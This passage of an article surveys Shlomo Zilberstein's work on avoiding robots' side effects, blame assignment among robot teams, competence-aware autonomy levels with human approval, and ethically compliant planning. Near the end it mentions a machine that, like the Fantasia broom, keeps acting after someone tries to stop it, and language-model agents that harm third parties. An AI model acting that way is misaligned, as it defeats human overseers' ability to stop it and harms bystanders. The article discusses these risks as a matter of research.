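The controller clearly learned something useful from labels that applied only to whole trips, but these tests make little use of its memory. With a threshold of zero, the robot has to keep practically the whole rug clean, just as it would if every crossing counted separately. In the driving test, the original policy's side effects were all severe, and a single splash near a pedestrian is enough to cause a severe side effect. A better test would require the car to ration its splashes over a trip.

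The older lexicographic method still caused side effects in at least 94 percent of runs, but this comparison is also weak evidence about memory, because the older method did just as badly on ordinary Markovian side effects, even with a perfect model of them. It failed because it limits slack state by state. In one small example, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which used exactly its slack of 5. The older method never wrapped the box, but the new one did, because it treats the slack as a budget for the whole task.

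Somebody still has to choose the features that the controller observes in the new method. If nobody lists puddles, the controller can't learn about splashing. Srivastava and colleagues also leave noisy labels and continuous states to future work. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) describes how to use neural networks to handle continuous problems and larger state spaces, but a neural network is harder to inspect than a controller with eight nodes.

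### Harm that takes more than one robot

Suppose four robots push boxes in adjacent rooms. One robot pushing a box bothers nobody, but on some floors two neighbors pushing at the same time make a loud noise. A complaint from the owner to one of the robots is confusing, because the same push was acceptable a minute earlier when the neighbor was idle.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), which Zilberstein also co-wrote, addresses this case. It assumes that each robot is harmless on its own, that only small groups cause harm together, and that the harm is immediate and not catastrophic. The method also needs a graph showing which robots belong to which group. The total penalty is then the sum of the groups' penalties.

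Each robot first uses Q-learning to estimate, by trial and error, how much reward each action will eventually bring in its own task. It does this without consulting the others. It then rules out any action that would reduce its expected task reward by more than its slack allows. In each group, one robot keeps a shared table of how much harm the group's joint actions cause. The robots exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the least total harm, without having to reveal their task models to one another.

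The penalties come from a simulator, which learns them from people who approve or reject joint actions. A random forest extends these judgments to new situations, as in the single-agent method.

With six box-pushing robots, the method removed about 60 percent of the side effects. A version without communication, in which the members of a group split each penalty equally, removed about 50 percent and used more slack. The best result was a 90 percent reduction with seven robots on larger grids, but average slack use there was about 36 percent, compared with less than 8 percent in the smaller problems. Choudhury and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as not using much slack. In a second test, painting robots blocked narrow corridors when more than one entered at a time. Five of them halved their side effects using penalties learned from feedback.

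### Dividing the blame

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) object that the coordination step is intractable for large problems. How serious this is depends on the graph. Choudhury and colleagues tested tree-shaped graphs, where finding the best joint action is fairly easy as long as the groups are small. It gets harder when many overlapping groups interact, and tests with at most seven robots provide little evidence about such cases.

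Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid joint decisions by giving each robot its own share of the penalty. A central monitor first computes the penalty for what all the robots are doing together. It then asks how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had differed in a relevant respect, such as the size of the shelf it was carrying, while everything else stayed the same. For robot i in joint state s, the formula is

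bᵢ(s) = ½ [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

Bᵢ(s) = R(s) × bᵢ(s) / Σ bⱼ(s)

Here Bᵢ is robot i's share of the blame, R(s) is the joint penalty, R* is the largest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The minimum runs over the reachable alternatives s′ for robot i, and the sum runs over all the robots.

In an invented example, two robots block a corridor. The joint penalty is 6, and the largest possible penalty is 10. The first robot carries a large shelf, and the penalty would have been 2 if it had carried a small one. The second carries a small shelf, and the penalty would have been 9 if it had carried a large one. Ignoring ε, b is ½(10 + 6 − 2) = 7 for the first robot and ½(10 + 6 − 9) = 3.5 for the second, so the first gets a penalty of 4 and the second gets 2. The second robot still receives some blame even though carrying a large shelf would have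 been worse, because adding R* keeps the shares from becoming negative.

Each robot then plans alone, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second. The shares are based only on the robots' original behavior, so if they all change their routes, they may cause harm in places where nobody has assigned any blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict blame in new situations, and can include the hypothetical alternatives in its training data.

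They simulated underwater robots collecting samples near coral, robots cooking in a kitchen, and robots carrying shelves in a warehouse. Blame assignment reduced the penalty more than the other methods they tried, even when only half of the robots changed their policies. With 100 robots, the basic version took about 4 minutes for the underwater problem and 12 minutes for the warehouse, but almost three and a half hours for the kitchen. They did not run Choudhury and colleagues' method, so the experiments don't show how much faster their own method is.

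They also tested two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, on delivery tasks in a space where the robots could not avoid side effects completely. When each robot followed its original policy, 40.33 percent of the states the robots encountered involved side effects. Blame assignment lowered that share to 10.33 percent. A standard method that compares joint penalties to judge each robot's contribution lowered it to 38.86 percent, and a method that makes each robot weigh its own reward against the effects on others raised it to 46.83 percent.

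The physical test is encouraging, but it used only two robots, so it can't show whether the method scales. The method also relies on a central monitor that already has the joint penalty, from its designers or from human feedback, and on tasks that the robots can complete independently.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that language-model agents that help one another can significantly harm third parties, so more cooperation does not always prevent side effects.

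## Knowing when not to act alone: his wider account of safe autonomy

Side effects are one case of a more general problem that Zilberstein has worked on for decades. UMass Amherst describes his lab's basic question as what it means for an agent to be rational when it lacks the knowledge or computing power to find the best action. His approach is to have the agent reason about its own limits, including whether more thinking is worth the time and whether it should act without a person's help.

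### Deciding when to stop thinking

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment with a usable answer, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. For example, a delivery robot could start with any route that reaches the goal and keep searching for shorter ones. Deciding when to stop searching is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

A monitor makes this decision by weighing the expected improvement from more search against the delay. It can estimate the improvement from a performance profile, a record of how answer quality has grown with running time in the past. If the profile predicts that one more second of search will shorten the trip by four seconds, the robot should keep searching, because it will save three seconds overall. Once another second would shorten the trip by only half a second, the robot should leave. Some searches stall before they find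 a much better answer, so a monitor that looks only one second ahead can stop too early. A more careful monitor also uses the rest of the profile.

Robots can miss the chance to act by deliberating for too long. Robohub's *Programming safety into self-driving cars* (2015) describes work by Alan Winfield of Bristol Robotics Laboratory, whose robots often did this when faced with hard decisions.

But more computation doesn't help when the agent's model leaves out a rug. The agent needs someone who has the missing knowledge.

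### Choosing an action and a level of autonomy

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe an agent that plans how much human help to use as well as what to do. Zilberstein is one of the authors, along with researchers from Nissan's alliance laboratory in Silicon Valley. Their main example has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the agent can receive |
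|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and takes over if necessary | An override, or no intervention |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | Normally none |

The agent works as follows:

1. Its designers give it an autonomy profile, which lists the levels it may use for each action in each state.
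2. It makes a plan that assigns both an action and a level to every state. According to *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the plan may never use a level that the profile forbids.
3. It carries out the plan and records how the person responds at each level.
4. It uses these records to predict future responses, then plans again.
5. If a neighboring level looks cheaper but the profile forbids it, the agent asks the person for permission to try it.

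Basich and colleagues call the last step gated exploration. A car learning by ordinary trial and error could find out whether it can handle a crossing alone by driving across it.

Some limits in the profile are permanent, such as a law against autonomous driving in school zones. Others are tentative, and the person can relax them as the agent demonstrates competence. Basich and colleagues recommend starting with strict limits where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where testing has shown little risk. Limits that are too strict may keep the agent from ever reaching its best level, while limits that are too loose may let it do damage before it learns.

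The predictions matter because the person's response affects what happens next. When the agent acts under supervision, the probability of reaching state s′ is

P(s′) = P(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + P(override) × H(s, a, s′)

T is the usual transition probability, and H is the probability that the person moves the system to s′ after taking over. At the verified level, the agent stays where it was if the person disapproves.

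The planner minimizes a total cost that covers the action itself, operating at the chosen level, and the person's effort. In the simplest version, this cost is a weighted sum, so someone has to decide how many seconds of delay a minute of a driver's attention is worth. Zilberstein's side-effect methods avoid this kind of conversion by ranking objectives.

### What counts as competence

Basich and colleagues define the agent's competence for an action as the level with the lowest expected cost, assuming the agent knows exactly how the person will respond:

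competence(s, a) = the level l that minimizes q(s, a, l)

where q is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and then continuing optimally. The best level is usually the highest one the person allows, but not always. If a supervisor keeps overriding the agent, asking for approval first may be cheaper.

This definition measures the person and the agent together. Basich and colleagues point out that a person who underestimates the robot can keep its competence low. I worry more than they seem to about the opposite mistake. A supervisor who doesn't notice the dirt on a rug won't intervene, and the robot will learn that it can push boxes there without objection.

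The system does have an important advantage when the person knows something the robot doesn't. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version, emphasizes that the agent has to respect its limits but doesn't have to understand the reasons for them. A robot whose sensors can't detect black ice can still obey a rule against crossing a certain sidewalk alone. Similarly, an owner could require approval for pushing boxes through the living room, and the robot could comply even if its model didn't include the rug.

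### The delivery robot experiment

Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivers packages on a campus, where it has to cross streets and get through doors. Some crosswalks have poor visibility, but the robot's model doesn't include this. The robot can see whether a door is blue, green or red, but the colors mean different things in different buildings. At first, it must either ask for approval or hand over control at these obstacles, though it can act alone elsewhere.

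When the robot repeated the same delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows:

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, the robot no longer asked for approval. It performed seven eighths of the actions alone and left the rest to the person. The person's share was the same as at the start, so the saving came from less asking and supervising.

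At that point, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was using the least-cost level in nearly all the states its policy could reach. It was doing so in about 90 percent of all states, because it had stopped visiting many places and learned nothing more about them. With random deliveries, it came close to 100 percent across the whole campus, but this took about 450 episodes and 375 signals.

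These signal counts are more realistic than the 7,000 queries allowed in the side-effect experiments. Every signal also comes from help the person gives during a delivery, not from separate training. Still, this was a simulation, and the early episodes would require a lot of the person's attention.

Basich and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually settles on the best level for every action. The proof assumes that the agent keeps getting feedback in every situation and that its estimates converge. It also assumes a path from the agent's starting level to the best one through levels the person will allow. A person who would trust the agent to act alone but refuses to supervise it could therefore keep it from reaching the best level.

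### When the feedback is inconsistent

The proof allows for occasional human error but assumes that the person rarely gives different answers to the same question. People may also change their standards as they get to know a robot. Basich and colleagues argue that early mistakes won't matter in the long run if the robot's abilities stay fixed and the person's standards eventually settle. They suggest speeding this up with a training period and explicit criteria for feedback.

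A harder case is feedback that only looks inconsistent. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model doesn't distinguish push doors from pull doors. The person consistently approves pushing and rejects pulling, but the answers look random to the robot.

In an invented example, the cost is 1 for the robot to open a door, 1 to ask, and 4 to have the person open it. If half the doors open with a push, asking every time and handing over after a refusal has an average cost of 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Always handing over has a cost of 4, so the robot keeps asking. If it could tell the doors apart and had permission to open the right ones alone, the average cost would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.

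Basich and colleagues say the robot still converges to its competence when feedback looks random, though that competence may be low. This failure is safer than the one in the side-effect experiments, where an agent with missing features kept causing harm. Here the missing feature creates work for the person, who has to answer questions and open doors.

The 2022 article adds a method for reducing this burden, called iterative state space refinement. When the agent can't predict the feedback well, it gradually divides its states more finely using information it already has, so the person doesn't have to explain anything. But if the robot has no data related to which way a door opens, dividing its states won't reveal the difference.

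In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) have a robot learn to predict its perception errors before it enters a new environment. Once there, it learns which of these errors are likely to make its task fail. In simulation, the method did better than one based on failure frequencies, and the team also tested it on a real robot. Designers don't have to list every kind of failure in advance, but the method covers only failures that come from perception.

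### When the driver doesn't take over

Handing control to a person can fail. A driver who has been reading email needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. Robohub quotes Zilberstein asking what happens if the person doesn't do as asked while "the car is moving at sixty miles per hour".

At that speed, a car covers about 27 meters per second. If a driver may need 10 seconds to respond and the car needs 200 meters to pull over safely, the car has to request a handover at least 470 meters before the point it can't handle. If it waits until it gets there, the driver may still take over successfully, but the car can't pull over safely if the driver doesn't.

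Zilberstein calls the solution fault-tolerant planning, which can cope with a certain number of errors by the person responsible for part of the plan. The car alerts the driver in advance. If the driver doesn't respond, the car moves to the side of the road and stops. The plan must therefore keep a safe option available as long as its success depends on the driver.

The car can also choose a route that reduces the need for handovers, as Wray and colleagues' planner did when the driver was tired. The 2022 article gives another reason to plan ahead, since an ethical constraint may forbid the car from handing control to a drowsy driver.

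Competence-aware systems also have to account for timing. Basich and colleagues simulated a car stuck behind an obstacle that it can pass only by entering the oncoming lane. Before pulling out, the car may ask for approval or let the driver take over. Once in that lane, stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous, so the car can only continue under supervision or hand over control. The researchers also limited how far the system could generalize, so approval to edge out when an oncoming car is far away doesn't lead it to predict approval at any other distance.

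Basich and colleagues' model doesn't represent the steps of the handover, which they treat as a separate problem that a complete system would also need to solve. The model includes a penalty for involving a person and records the previous level of autonomy, so it can discourage constant switching. But it only roughly captures a driver who grows tired or frustrated over a long trip.

In 2015, Zilberstein expected people to supervise or co-pilot cars for a long time before the cars became fully autonomous, if they ever did. He cited legal, ethical and economic barriers as well as technical ones. Driverless taxis have since entered service in several cities, but handovers still matter for cars that rely on a driver.

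### Putting moral rules before the task

Human help is useful when the agent doesn't know the relevant limits, but designers can build a limit into the planner if they can state it in advance. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) do this in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, a major AI conference.

An ethically compliant system has a task and a moral principle. The principle acts as a test that every policy either passes or fails. The planner then solves

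maximize V(π), subject to π passing the moral principle

where V(π) is the expected task reward of policy π.

This reverses the priority in Zilberstein's side-effect methods. Suppose a delivery van can speed past a school and arrive in 20 minutes, or drive past slowly and arrive in 26. If the task ranks first with a slack of 5 minutes, the van has to speed, because the slow policy takes 6 minutes longer. A moral principle that forbids speeding past schools removes the fast policy, however much longer the slow one takes. If the principle rules out every policy, the van has no acceptable way to make the delivery.

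Svegliato and colleagues offer principles based on three ethical theories. Under divine command theory, some things are simply forbidden, so a principle based on it could rule out any policy that might lead to a forbidden state. Prima facie duties, such as driving carefully near pedestrians and keeping traffic moving, can conflict with and outweigh one another. In virtue ethics, good conduct is what a person of good character would do, which a designer could represent with examples of good driving.

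The researchers tested the approach's accuracy in driving simulations and its usability in a study with planning and robotics experts. These tests can show whether developers can apply a chosen theory and whether the car then complies with it, but they can't show which theory is right or whether pedestrians and passengers would accept the developers' choice. In the related paper *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) add principles that depend on a moral community, roughly the group whose interests count.

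A moral principle, like a reordering of objectives, covers only harms that the model represents, so unforeseen side effects still require feedback or supervision.

### "Fully aligned AI is a fantasy"

Zilberstein made a broader argument about AI in an interview on October 25, 2026, at a conference at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The Hebrew science site Hayadan published the interview a month later as Avi Blizovsky's *Prof. Shlomo Zilberstein* (2026), under a headline that quotes his remark that fully aligned AI is a fantasy.

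His example comes from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in Disney's film *Fantasia*. The apprentice orders a broom to carry buckets of water, and it keeps going until the house floods. When he tries to break the broom, it splits into smaller brooms that keep carrying water. Zilberstein says this is exactly the alignment problem, because "faithful obedience to instructions won't necessarily give you what you want".

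According to Blizovsky, Zilberstein regards alignment as a continuing process. He argues that people can't count on AI systems' goals to match their own exactly, and should plan for when they don't. He made the same kind of argument about drivers in 2015, except that the unreliable party was the person.

The broom also shows that alignment can be hard to separate from side effects. The order to fetch water was acceptable, but the house flooded because the broom didn't account for how much water it could hold. By the standard in Saisubramanian and colleagues' survey, the flood looks a lot like a side effect, though one too serious for methods that put the task first.

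The splitting broom is a different and more difficult kind of failure for Zilberstein's methods. Competence-aware systems are designed on the assumption that the human always has authority over the agent, so an override works. Planning for a machine that keeps going after someone tries to stop it would require safeguards outside that model, such as a physical power cutoff or limits on what the machine can reach.

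Zilberstein has also begun to study groups of language-model agents. He helped create Terrarium, a testbed for examining how such groups behave when some agents are malicious or their communication is compromised. In a project with Eugene Bagdasarian, described in Schmidt Sciences' *Shlomo Zilberstein*, he is developing a way for AI agents to evaluate one another's trustworthiness and adjust their behavior accordingly.
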